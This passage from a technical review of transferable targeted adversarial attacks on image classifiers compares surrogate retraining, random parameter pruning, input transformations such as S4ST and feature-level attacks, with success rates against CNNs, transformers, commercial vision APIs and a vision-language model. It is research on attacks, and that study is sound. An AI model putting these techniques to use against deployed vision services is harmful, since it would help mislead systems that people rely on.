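| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
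| Ordinary | 7.7 | 63.7 | 56.2 |
| Weight scaling only | 35.0 | 84.7 | 77.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 46.5 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
| Both | 70.3 | 93.0 | 88.7 |

Weight scaling alone more than quadrupled the success rate on Inception-v3 without any training. The proposed explanation, that the scaled network approximates the average of many pruned networks, is less certain. Wu and colleagues compared the scaled network's logits with the average logits of up to 100 pruned networks. The difference was about 30 units, slightly more than the pruned networks' spread of about 26. They accept this difference because it is within three standard deviations, but an average over 100 networks should match much more closely if the approximation is good. The similar success rates of attacks on the scaled network and on the pruned ensemble are better evidence for the explanation.

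Both stages of the retraining also contribute. On Inception-v3, attacking the fine-tuned copy directly gave 29.6%, self-distillation without the fine-tuned copy gave 32.2%, and combining the two gave 46.5%.

Ma and colleagues retrain the surrogate toward a second network in one pass through the training set, but they focused on untargeted attacks.

### Sampling the surrogate's weights

A Bayesian model replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over many plausible sets. The attacker then looks for an image that works across that distribution:

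$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[J_\theta(x', t)\right] \approx \min_{x'} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J_{\theta_m}(x', t)$$

where $q$ is the distribution and each $\theta_m$ is a set of weights drawn from it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use a Gaussian approximation for $q$ and optionally fine-tune the surrogate first. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) describes a later version as equivalent to attacking infinitely many surrogates with varied inputs. Li, Guo and colleagues report an average gain of roughly 19 percentage points on ImageNet, but this headline figure doesn't single out targeted attacks.

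A related method, LGV, has also been tested on targeted attacks. It trains the surrogate for extra epochs (full passes through the training set) and saves its weights along the way. Using 40 versions of ResNet-50 saved over ten epochs, Wu and colleagues raised targeted success from 7.8% to 54.5% on Inception-v3 and from 53.8% to 84.0% on VGG-16. SASD-WS achieved higher rates, 70.3% and 88.7%, with a single network.

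### Random parameter pruning

Su and colleagues argue that targeted attacks overfit because they depend on a very small part of the surrogate. They score the importance of each parameter $\theta_i$ for a finished adversarial image by estimating how much the loss would change without it:

$$I(\theta_i) = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2$$

They then removed the 0.5% of ResNet-50's parameters with the highest scores and tested the same image on the pruned network. Seven existing attacks had each succeeded at least 98% of the time on the intact network, but their success rates fell to between 16.0% and 51.3% on the pruned one, with CFM the highest. Removing the 0.5% with the lowest scores had almost no effect.

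Two other results complicate the argument. An attack that renders the picture onto 3D objects fell to 19.9% and BSR only to 36.7%, yet the 3D attack transferred better to transformers, so dependence on a few parameters can't fully determine transfer. Removing the most important parameters during the attack also lowered average success, from 42.0% without pruning to 38.9% with the top 0.001% removed and 0.2% with the top 1% removed. If dependence on those parameters were the problem, removing them should have helped. Su and colleagues argue that losing them damages the surrogate itself. That is plausible, but the same damage may explain part of the drop in their first test.

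Their method, the Random Parameter Pruning Attack (RaPA), removes parameters at random instead. Before each gradient computation, it sets each parameter in the surrogate's linear and normalisation layers to zero with a small probability $p$, 0.05 for ResNet-50. The rest of the attack is unchanged. Su and colleagues approximate the average loss over these random masks as

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2$$

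and interpret the second term as a penalty that evens out the parameters' importance.

This derivation is loose. Random pruning lowers each parameter by $p\,\theta_i$ on average, which adds a first-order term that Su and colleagues drop. That term shrinks with $p$ no faster than the penalty does, so a small $p$ doesn't justify dropping it. The penalty is also a plain sum, so it depends on total importance, not on how evenly that importance is spread across the parameters. In their measurements, however, importance was more evenly spread under RaPA than under the other attacks.

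RaPA can also be seen as an ensemble of randomly pruned copies of one network. Raising $p$ makes the copies more varied but less accurate, and average success with ResNet-50 peaked at $p = 0.05$. Pruning only the normalisation layers worked almost as well as the full method (72.1% compared with 72.4%). These layers rescale each feature channel, so setting a scale to zero removes that channel's signal. On ResNet-50, RaPA therefore works largely by removing the signal from random channels.

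The main tests ran every method for up to 1,000 steps with five gradient computations per step, far more than most papers use. The table compares RaPA with CFM, in per cent. The CNN averages cover ten networks, including the surrogate when it is a CNN, and the transformer averages cover five transformers and CLIP.

| Surrogate | CNNs, CFM | CNNs, RaPA | Transformers, CFM | Transformers, RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
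| ResNet-50 | 86.5 | 89.0 | 32.2 | 45.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.6 | 86.0 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 54.9 | 68.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |

Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM), which adds learned disturbances to CFM, averaged 33.3% success on the transformer group with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. RaPA's lead on CNNs is small with a ResNet-50 surrogate, where success is already high, and larger in harder cases. With a ViT surrogate, RaPA averaged 51.2% on the ten CNNs, against 40.1% for CFM.

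RaPA's advantage over CFM was bigger with newer and larger surrogates. With ConvNeXtV2-L, a 2023 CNN with 198 million parameters, RaPA averaged 46.4% on CNNs and 56.7% on transformers, while CFM averaged 20.6% and 28.4%. With MambaVision-T, a 2025 network that combines attention with another way of processing sequences, RaPA averaged 63.8% on CNNs and CFM averaged 12.5%. But a newer surrogate isn't always better, since RaPA's average on CNNs was much higher with the old ResNet-50 than with either of these.

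RaPA also works with retrained surrogates. Against the same six transformer-based victims, SASD-WS averaged 42.2% from a ResNet-50 surrogate, and replacing its weight scaling with RaPA raised the average to 51.6%. Combining RaPA with DSM, which trains the surrogate on another network's output probabilities, gave the best average, 58.3%, compared with 20.6% for DSM alone.

### Training a generator against disagreement

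M3D starts from a bound on how often a targeted attack can fail. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, consider a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that all do well on the task and assume that it contains both the surrogate $h_s$ and the victim $h_b$. Let $f_t$ be a function that assigns every image to the target class. Then, with high probability,

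$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, f_t) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s, f_t) + \sup_{h,\,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h, h') + \Omega$$

Each $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much two classifiers differ on the adversarial images, a hat marks an estimate from a sample, and $\Omega$ is a minor term for sampling error. The attack's failure rate on the victim is therefore at most about its failure rate on the surrogate plus the largest disagreement between any two good classifiers. If the attack fails on 2% of images against the surrogate and no two good classifiers disagree on more than 10%, it fails on at most about 12% against the victim.

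The proof starts with the triangle inequality: the victim's distance from the target label is at most the surrogate's distance from it plus the distance between the two models. The distance between the models is at most the largest disagreement in $\mathcal{H}$.

The bound guarantees almost nothing for ordinary attacks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, targeted attacks always succeeded on the surrogate but failed on the victim about 98% of the time, so the disagreement term must have been close to its maximum. The bound is more useful for identifying what to reduce. Most attacks lower only the first term, the failure rate on the surrogate, while M3D is designed to lower the disagreement term as well.

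Like TTP, it trains a generator for each target class, but against two surrogates that start from the same pre-trained weights. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Update the generator so that both surrogates assign its images to the target class and give similar output probabilities for them.
2. Update the surrogates so that they still classify clean pictures correctly but disagree as much as possible on the generator's images.

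The generator therefore has to find perturbations that work even on models trained to give different outputs for them. Two surrogates with the same architecture can't represent every good classifier, so the difference between their outputs may be well below the maximum in the bound.

Even so, the disagreement term accounts for most of M3D's gain. With ResNet-50 surrogates and VGG-19 as the victim, a generator trained on one fixed surrogate had a targeted success rate of 71.3%. Using two surrogates that continued to train raised this to 76.9%, and adding the disagreement term raised it to 92.4%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate architecture and ResNet-152 as the victim, M3D reached 68.4%, compared with 27.2% for the earlier generator TTP. The two generators caused misclassification about equally often, so M3D mainly made the errors more likely to match the target. It still did badly on strongly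 defended victims, with a success rate of 0.9% on a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to one level per colour value.

### What the methods cost

The methods differ greatly in what the attacker must have before the attack begins.

| Method | Extra training | Data | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly robust surrogate | Full adversarial training, or none with released weights | Training set, or none | One gradient per step |
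| Ensemble of public models | None | None | One gradient per model per step |
| LGV | Ten epochs | Training set | One gradient per step |
| SASD-WS | Fine-tuning a copy, then under one epoch of distillation | Training set | One gradient per step |
| RaPA | None | None | Five gradients per step in the main tests |
| M3D | A generator and two surrogates per target class | 49,950 training pictures | One pass through the generator |

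Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every update first requires an attack on the training images. Springer and colleagues therefore relied on released ImageNet models, so they tested only ResNet-50 as a surrogate. Once trained, M3D needs little computation per image, but covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 generators.

An attacker with one pre-trained classifier and no training data can use RaPA, or weight scaling without the retraining. The attacker can also download a slightly robust ResNet-50 that is already trained.

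## Transforming and mixing the input image

An attacker can also leave the surrogate as it is and change the image it receives. Before computing each gradient, the attacker alters the current image at random, for example by resizing it. The objective becomes

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[J(T(x'), t)\right]$$

where $T$ is a randomly drawn transformation. The gradient passes back through $T$ to the pixels of $x'$, so the finished adversarial image is not itself resized. Most of these attacks draw one transformation per step and let momentum average the gradients over many steps. Suppose a pattern works only because it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters. Enlarging the image slightly breaks the alignment, so the gradients that favour this pattern vary from step to step and partly cancel. Patterns that keep working accumulate, and they should depend less on the surrogate's quirks.

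Targeted attacks from a single ordinary surrogate rarely transfer without changes to the input image. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran a momentum attack with blurred gradients on ResNet-50 for 900 steps and tested the resulting images on 14 other networks. Average targeted success was 0.8% without a transformation, 22.4% with an early resizing method and 83.0% with their own method.

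### Resizing, dimming, mixing and rendering

**Diverse Inputs (DI)** enlarges the image by a random factor and pads it to a fixed size, with the picture in a random position, before passing it to the surrogate. In a typical setting, a 299-pixel image grows to at most 330 pixels, and the attack applies the change with a probability of 0.7 at each step. **Resized Diverse Inputs (RDI)** always applies the change, then shrinks the padded image back to the original size. With a maximum of 340 pixels, this leaves the picture at 88% to 100% of its original width.

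**SI**, short for scale-invariant, scales the pixel values rather than the size of the image. It halves them repeatedly to make five copies, each darker than the last, and averages the gradients:

$$g = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_{x'} J\left(\frac{x'}{2^i},\, t\right)$$

**Admix** adds a faint copy of another image. With the usual weight of 0.2 and three other images $x_1, x_2, x_3$ from the same batch, the gradient is

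$$g = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \nabla_{x'} J(x' + 0.2\,x_j,\, t)$$

If a pixel has the value 120 and the same pixel in the other image has the value 200, the surrogate receives 160. The name Admix recalls mixup, a training method that blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, but Admix doesn't mix labels. The attacker optimizes for the target class alone, and the surrogate's weights stay fixed. The attacker uses the other images only to compute the gradient and doesn't add them to the finished adversarial image.

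**Object-based Diverse Input (ODI)** draws the image on the surface of a randomly chosen 3D object and renders the object under random conditions. The surrogate receives a bent, tilted and differently lit version of the image, and the perturbation must still make it predict the target class.

### How the older methods compare

*Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) used these methods as baselines for CFM, which mixes images inside the surrogate's layers rather than at the input. Every attack used a ResNet-50 surrogate, the logit loss, momentum, blurred gradients and 300 steps. The paper also tested variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using the gradients at five nearby images.

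The published averages cover ten networks, including the surrogate. The table adds two more averages, one over the other nine networks and one over five transformer-based victims. All values are percentages.

| Method | All ten networks | Nine, without the surrogate | Five transformers | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 37.7 | 30.9 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| RDI | 49.4 | 44.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Admix with RDI | 58.0 | 53.5 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
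| Variance tuning with RDI | 58.3 | 53.9 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| SI with RDI | 62.8 | 58.8 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| Admix and SI with RDI | 67.2 | 63.7 | 17.3 | 49.2 |
| ODI | 69.2 | 66.0 | 20.4 | 9.1 |

The Admix and SI rows include RDI, so most of their success may come from resizing. Admix adds 8.6 points to RDI's ten-network average and SI adds 13.4. In the tests by Liu, Peng and colleagues, which used neither DI nor RDI, Admix had an average success rate of only 2.1% and SI 4.4%, so both seem to work mainly as supplements to resizing.

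The ranking of the methods also depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3, Admix does slightly better than SI on the other nine networks (9.2% against 7.6%). ODI's lead is much larger with this surrogate (21.7% against 3.1% for DI).

With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the methods' success rates are close together. Averages over the same ten networks range from 59.8% for variance tuning, which does worse than plain RDI, to 69.8% for ODI. This would be expected if adversarial training and random transformations both make the attack rely less on the surrogate's fragile features, because transformations have less to correct once training has removed many of those features.

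### Attacking crops and blocks

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* proposes that perturbations that work on more images also transfer better between models. It bases this on a test in which perturbations made for one image were added to all the others. Those made with DI, momentum and blurring produced their target class on more of the other images than those made with plain I-FGSM, and they also transfer better. Two attacks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the resulting method, Self-Universality, is easy to test.

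At each step, the attacker crops a random tenth of the clean image's area, enlarges the crop $\hat{x}$ to full size and adds the same perturbation $\delta$ to the crop and the whole image. The loss is

$$L = J(x+\delta, t) + J(\hat{x}+\delta, t) - \lambda \cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(\hat{x}+\delta)\big)$$

where $f_l$ gives the features of a fairly deep layer and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The last term rewards the perturbation for producing similar features on both backgrounds.

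The feature-alignment term accounts for most of the gain. With cross-entropy, average success over four surrogates rose from 9.8% to 10.9% when the attack added the crop, and to 15.6% when it also aligned the features. Crops from the centre did about as well as crops from the corners, so the crop doesn't need to show the main object. It must still be part of a picture. When random noise replaced it, success in transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 fell from 39.4% to 3.1%.

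The method needs many steps to help. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 using cross-entropy loss, it lowered the success rate from 27.1% to 6.2% after 20 steps, but raised it from 44.3% to 54.2% after 300 steps. Varying the input slows progress at first, which may be why random rotation and stretching hurt Sangxia Huang's targeted attacks in the 2017 competition.

The Everywhere attack also uses parts of the image, but it cuts up the perturbation along with the image. At each step, Zeng and colleagues divide the current adversarial image into a 4×4 grid, pick nine of the 16 blocks at random, and pad each to full size with the dataset's average colour. They then optimize the perturbation so that all nine padded blocks and the whole image are classified as the target. Each part of the perturbation therefore has to produce the target class by itself, whereas Self-Universality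 requires the whole perturbation to work on different backgrounds. This is meant to place evidence for the target class wherever the victim model's attention may fall.

The table gives average targeted success on four victim models after 200 steps, in per cent.

| Surrogate | Logit | Logit with Everywhere | CFM | CFM with Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
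| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 38.5 | 51.6 | 61.4 |
| VGG-16 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 26.8 |

Zeng and colleagues describe Everywhere's gain over the Logit attack as 28.8% to 300%, but these figures are relative, and the 300% is a rise from 2.1% to 8.4%. The largest absolute gain is 14.3 percentage points, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. Everywhere also helped when the target was the least likely class, raising the Logit attack's average success rate from 25.8% to 36.1% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service, it raised CFM's success from 26 to 47 of 100 images, using a slightly robust surrogate.

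Starting from a plain grey image with the target "chickadee", a small bird, the Logit attack produced a perturbation showing one large bird. Adding Everywhere produced at least four small ones, as intended.

### Simple scaling and S4ST

DI and RDI combine resizing with padding. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that scaling without random padding did better than either method at the same range of sizes and the same probability, and that widening the range helped further. The usual settings of DI and RDI were too conservative. In later tests by largely the same group, minor tuning raised DI from 22.4% to 36.6% and RDI from 27.3% to 41.7%. Combining enlargement with reduction reached 56.8%, close to ODI's 58.1% on the same 14 victim models.

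Their full method, S4ST, has three parts:

1. **Scaling.** With a probability of 0.9, draw a factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. For a factor below 1, shrink the picture and pad it with zeros. For a factor above 1, cut out a random patch and enlarge it to the original size, which avoids the cost of processing a larger image.
2. **Complementary changes.** Flip the image or change its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, choosing one of these at random.
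3. **Blocks.** Divide the image into a 2×3 grid and scale each block separately.

| Version, with a ResNet-50 surrogate | Average success on 14 victims (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling only | 58.2 | 1.24 |
| Scaling and complementary changes | 76.8 | 1.40 |
| Scaling in blocks | 74.3 | 1.31 |
| All three parts | 83.0 | 1.45 |
| ODI | 58.1 | 5.11 |
| H-Aug | 68.8 | 5.64 |

H-Aug, the strongest older method in this comparison, combines random transformations chosen to shift the surrogate's attention. S4ST beat it by 14.2 points in about a quarter of the time. In a separate test with ten target classes, S4ST averaged 77.7%, against 71.5% for CFM with RDI and 63.8% for the generator method M3D. Strongly defended networks remained difficult to attack, and S4ST succeeded on only 2.2% of images against a network trained to resist changes of up to one level per colour value.

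The attack also worked on systems that had not learned ImageNet's labels. It was tested with 100 images for each of five target classes, using a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The returned labels included the target or a close equivalent in 55.0% of cases on Google Cloud Vision, 66.8% on Microsoft Azure and 87.0% on Baidu. Qwen3-VL 8B, a 2025 model that answers questions about images, chose the target from six options in 67% of cases, and never did so for clean images.

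Liu, Peng and colleagues say they tuned S4ST without access to any victim model. They placed twelve basic transformations, such as rotation, in front of the surrogate and treated each combination as a substitute victim. They then chose the settings that worked best against these substitutes on 50 images, which took a little over two hours. This is useful for an attacker who gets no feedback. But the design wasn't entirely blind, because the earlier preprint had measured how well scaling worked on the same 14 victims. The 50 tuning images also came from the test set.

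The methods' inventors reported all these gains themselves. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, made ViT predict the target class for 32.2% of images in this comparison, but only 4.4% in Wang and colleagues' independent benchmark.

### What makes a transformation work

Some methods compute several gradients per step, which could explain their success even if the transformation itself doesn't help. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested this by giving each method ten randomly transformed copies per step instead of one. Success rates are again percentages averaged over seven CNNs and seven transformers.

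| Method | CNNs, one copy | CNNs, ten copies | Transformers, one copy | Transformers, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| BSR | 77.2 | 82.6 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| ODI | 73.7 | 87.0 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| H-Aug | 81.9 | 90.4 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| S4ST | 92.3 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Extra copies help only when the image is transformed, because otherwise all ten copies are identical. They help most against transformer models. But S4ST with one copy beats every other method with ten, so the kind of transformation matters more than the number of copies. Extra copies may also be a poor use of computation. Peng and colleagues found that BSR and three similar methods did better with one copy and more steps than with several copies and fewer steps.

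The Everywhere attack processes ten images per step while its baseline processes one, so the comparison equalizes steps but not computation. ODI gained 13 points on CNNs and 21 on transformers just from using ten copies, as much as many of Everywhere's gains. A fairer baseline would attack the whole image in ten random sizes at each step. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from covering the image with target evidence.

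Researchers most often explain the benefit of input transformations by the diversity they add. Early designers wanted transformations that barely changed the surrogate's loss, while later ones preferred strong changes and averaged over them. Liu, Peng and colleagues measured diversity by the surrogate's loss on transformed images, how far each transformation moved the surrogate's attention, and how large the surrogate's gradients were. Stronger settings that raised these measures often improved transfer within a single method, but all three measures were poor predictors of transfer across methods. Self-Universality's failure with random noise also suggests that diversity alone is not enough, since noise is extremely varied.

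The evidence for scaling is stronger. When Liu, Peng and colleagues ran full attacks with one basic transformation at a time, scaling reached 58.0%, while shearing and changes of perspective stayed below 49%. They attribute this to networks of very different designs all learning to recognise objects across scales, because photographs show objects at many sizes and most training programs crop and resize pictures at random.

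They support this account by comparing which images different networks treat as similar. For each of 1,000 images, they listed the 100 other images with the most similar features. The surrogate's list and a victim's shared 42% of their entries on average for clean images, but only 12% for images attacked without transformations. Resizing the attacked images brought the surrogate's lists closer to its lists for clean images than other basic transformations did, and it worked over a wider range of strengths. The attack seems to change the surrogate's features in a way that other networks don't share, and resizing partly undoes this.

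The earlier preprint gives a different explanation. A picture often contains several objects, and resizing it can make a different one more prominent. A perturbation that has to get all of them classified as the target would then resemble one trained on many pictures. As evidence, Peng and colleagues report that attacks that transferred better also pushed the picture's original top 50 classes further down the surrogate's ranking at various sizes. But any attack that strengthens the target across sizes might do that, whether or not it exploits overlooked objects.

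Liu, Peng and colleagues tested the role of training with three ResNet-50s that differed in how strongly their training images had been cropped and resized. Less random resizing made the network a worse surrogate and harder to attack. It also lowered accuracy on clean test images, from 93.2% with the standard amount to 79.3% with none. Lower accuracy may itself make a network a worse surrogate, but it wouldn't readily explain why the network was harder to attack. Even on the network trained without random resizing, scaling-based attacks still worked best, so the variety of sizes in the photographs themselves probably matters too.

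Scale can't be the whole explanation, because adding flips and colour changes to scaling gained almost 19 points. Liu, Peng and colleagues chose these changes because they overlapped least with scaling in tests on the surrogate. Rotation overlapped strongly with scaling, so adding it should help less. Removing any one of the five complementary changes lowered the result by at most 2.2 points, so no single one was essential.

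## Pulling an image's features toward the target class

The attacks described so far mostly compute their loss from the surrogate's output, even when they transform its input. An attacker can instead compute the loss at an intermediate layer and change the image until its features there resemble those of the target class. This approach rests on a guess that middle layers represent an image's content similarly in many networks, while the last layers convert that representation into scores in a way specific to each network. If so, the victim model's last layers should classify an image with the right middle-layer features as the target class.

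### Matching one picture

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried the simplest version, the Activation Attack. The attacker picks a real picture $x_t$ of the target class and a layer $l$, and minimises the distance between the two images' features:

$$L = \|f_l(x') - f_l(x_t)\|_2$$

The attack computes the gradient from layer $l$ back to the pixels, so the layers after $l$ don't affect it. It otherwise follows the momentum attack, taking ten signed steps. For each clean image, Inkawhich and colleagues chose a target class at random, then searched a small library of images from that class for the one whose features were farthest from the clean image's.

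For the attack to transfer, large changes to the features must change the label, even though the loss doesn't use labels. The victim model must also have learned features similar to the surrogate's, and the target class must lie in roughly the same direction from the clean image in both networks.

This seems to hold on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With a budget of about 18 levels, ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 75.1% of the images that the Activation Attack made on DenseNet-121, against 42.5% for a momentum attack on the output. For images made on VGG-19, the rates were 55.6% and 37.7%. On ImageNet, the advantage nearly vanished. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the Activation Attack succeeded on 2.6% of images and the output attack on 2.3%. The Activation Attack seldom moved the features into the target class, but it did move them well away from the true class. ResNet-50 mislabeled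 80.6% of its images, against 47.8% for the output attack.

The attack's low success rate on ResNet-50 was partly due to failures on its own surrogate, DenseNet-121. Only 2.6% of all ImageNet images reached the target class on ResNet-50, compared with 8.6% of those that had reached it on DenseNet-121. The attack therefore succeeded on at most about 30% of images on DenseNet-121.

### Why the picture and the layer matter

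A single image represents its class poorly. Its features are $f_l(x_t) = m + d$, where $m$ is the average for the class and $d$ is the image's difference from that average. The attack reduces the distance to $m + d$, so it optimizes the perturbation to reproduce both parts. If the image shows a fire truck in front of a brick wall, some of the perturbation budget goes into imitating the bricks. A different image of a fire truck would give a different $d$ and a different perturbation.

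ImageNet probably makes this worse. Inkawhich and colleagues compared the angles between features of pictures from the same class and from different classes, and found that no layer of DenseNet-121 separated the ImageNet classes well. So a target picture may have many neighbours from other classes, and moving toward it may not lead into a large region of its own class. They suggested aiming for the centre of several examples instead, which would remove most of $d$.

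The best layer also varied by model and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked best at the last layer before the output in DenseNet-121 and at a convolution in the middle of VGG-19. On ImageNet, it worked best at about the end of the second of DenseNet-121's four blocks, according to the layer numbering in the *Supplemental Material* to the same paper. The best layers usually separated the classes well, but the layer that separated them most was not always the best, and Inkawhich and colleagues did not consider their explanation conclusive.

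In the CIFAR-10 tests, success rose and fell with layer depth in the same way whichever network was the victim. An attacker can therefore find a good layer by testing on a second model of their own, without accessing the real victim.

### Learning what the target class looks like

The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) uses a small classifier instead of the single picture. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained one such classifier for each class and layer they wanted to attack. Each classifier takes the surrogate's features at layer $l$ as input and outputs $p_l(t \mid x)$, the probability that they come from a picture of class $t$. It has two hidden layers of 200 units and is trained on the ImageNet training set while the surrogate's weights stay fixed.

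The basic attack raises $p_l(t \mid x')$. One variant also lowers the corresponding probability for the true class. The most successful variant rewards any movement away from the original features:

$$\max_{x'} \; p_l(t \mid x') + \eta\,\frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2}$$

The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, with random targets from all 1,000 classes, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps.

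| Attack | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| FDA, target class only | 15.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| FDA, also lowering the true class | 21.7 | 23.4 | 15.9 | 10.2 |
| FDA, also moving away from the original features | 29.0 | 30.9 | 24.3 | 15.9 |

The last row is odd because Inkawhich and colleagues set $\eta$ to one millionth, which should make the second term hardly matter next to the first. It may matter because the program raises $p_l$ using cross-entropy, whose gradient fades once the small classifier gives the target class a probability near 1. Momentum then rescales what little gradient is left, so the second term can set the direction of the remaining steps. If this is right, the second term helps mainly by keeping the attack going after that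 point.

The table overstates how much targeting features helps, because it compares against a weak output attack, with only ten steps and no random resizing. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Zhao and colleagues' logit loss, with resizing and blurring, later did slightly better than FDA after 20 steps and about three times as well after 300. The test images and other settings differed between the two experiments, but FDA's lead over output attacks in general can't be close to tenfold.

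FDA's success also depends heavily on the surrogate. In a test with ten target classes, the average success rate using each surrogate's best layer was 34% for DenseNet-121, 18% for ResNet-50 and 2.3% for VGG-19.

### Why middle layers transfer best

FDA's best layer was at the end of the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121 and near the end of the third of four in ResNet-50. To find out why, Inkawhich and colleagues trained small classifiers at many depths in the surrogate and the victim, and measured how much each attack raised the target class's probability in each classifier.

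The output attack raised it mostly in the surrogate's last layers, and much less in the victim. FDA from its best layer raised it throughout both networks. FDA from an early layer raised it near the input, but the effect faded in later layers. The images from this early-layer attack still fooled the victim very often. The network amplified the disturbance as it passed through the layers, but not toward the target class.

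Inkawhich and colleagues also compared the small classifiers' predictions with the surrogate's final output. Agreement was low in early layers and began to rise sharply just after the best layer. They take this as the point where a network stops building a description of the image and starts using it to produce its own output. Features before that point don't yet define the target class, and features after it define the class in a way that other networks may not share.

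The account is plausible, though it rests on one best layer in each of three networks. Agreement with the output has to rise at some layer, since the last classifier takes the output itself as its input. The best layer hardly depends on the victim, which fits the account but would also fit any other property of the surrogate that makes some layers easier to attack.

A more direct explanation for VGG-19's weakness is that its features keep the classes less distinct. Inkawhich and colleagues counted the small attack steps needed to make a classifier 99.9% sure that an image belonged to another class, then subtracted the number needed for the image's own class. The difference was much smaller in VGG-19 than in the other two networks. An image can therefore look like the target class to VGG-19 without carrying much evidence that distinguishes that class from others.

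### Attacking several layers at once

In the same year, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, extended FDA to a set of layers and added cross-entropy at the output:

$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_{l} \lambda_l \left[ p_l(t \mid x') + \eta\,\frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2} \right] - \gamma\, J(x', t)$$

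The layer weights $\lambda_l$ are equal and add up to 1. The table shows the targeted success rate, in per cent, of attacks crafted on ResNet-50, again after ten steps. Each figure is an average over 75,000 attacks. MobileNetV2 is a small CNN designed for phones.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
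| One layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| One layer and the output | 40.3 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| Five layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 15.1 |
| Five layers and the output | 57.9 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

Although an attack on the output alone transfers badly, adding the output term to the one-layer attack roughly doubled its success, and so did adding four more layers. When the attack used only intermediate layers, evidence for the target class dropped sharply in the last few layers of both networks, and the output term restored much of it. This suggests that the right middle-layer features don't reliably lead a victim's last layers to the right label.

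Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers one at a time by testing candidates on held-out images, with DenseNet-121 as the stand-in victim. The first column may therefore slightly overstate how well the method works. They reused the same layers for the other three victims.

The five-layer attack with the output term also beat output attacks that used ensembles of up to five surrogates in almost all the tests. The ensembles improved most when the added surrogate came from the same architecture family as the victim, such as VGG-19 for a VGG-16 victim.

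#### Networks trained on different pictures

Inkawhich and colleagues also tested surrogate and victim models that shared no training images. They made two sets of 15 broad classes, with ten classes appearing in both. The "bird" class contained bramblings, juncos and three other species in one set, and robins, chickadees and three others in the other set.

A ResNet-50 trained on the first set served as the surrogate for attacking a DenseNet-121 trained on the second. The five-layer attack with the output term succeeded on 63.1% of images, compared with 11.7% for the plain output attack. When both networks were trained on the second set, the five-layer attack succeeded on 78.5%, so training the surrogate on different pictures lowered the success rate by only about 15 points. This is good evidence that networks learn similar features for a class even from different examples of it, at least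 for broad classes.

The output term stopped helping when the networks' labels differed more. With a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the same 15-class victim, using five layers alone gave 45.5%. Adding the output term lowered this to 36.3%, probably because the surrogate's class boundaries were too different from the victim's to be a useful guide. With a 15-class surrogate and a 1,000-class victim, no version exceeded 13%. Training the surrogate on a larger subset with 20 classes raised the best result to 24.3%.

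### Training a generator to match the class

FDA first learns a class's features and then attacks each image separately. Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP) trains a generator instead. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* describes how a surrogate with fixed weights guides the generator's training.

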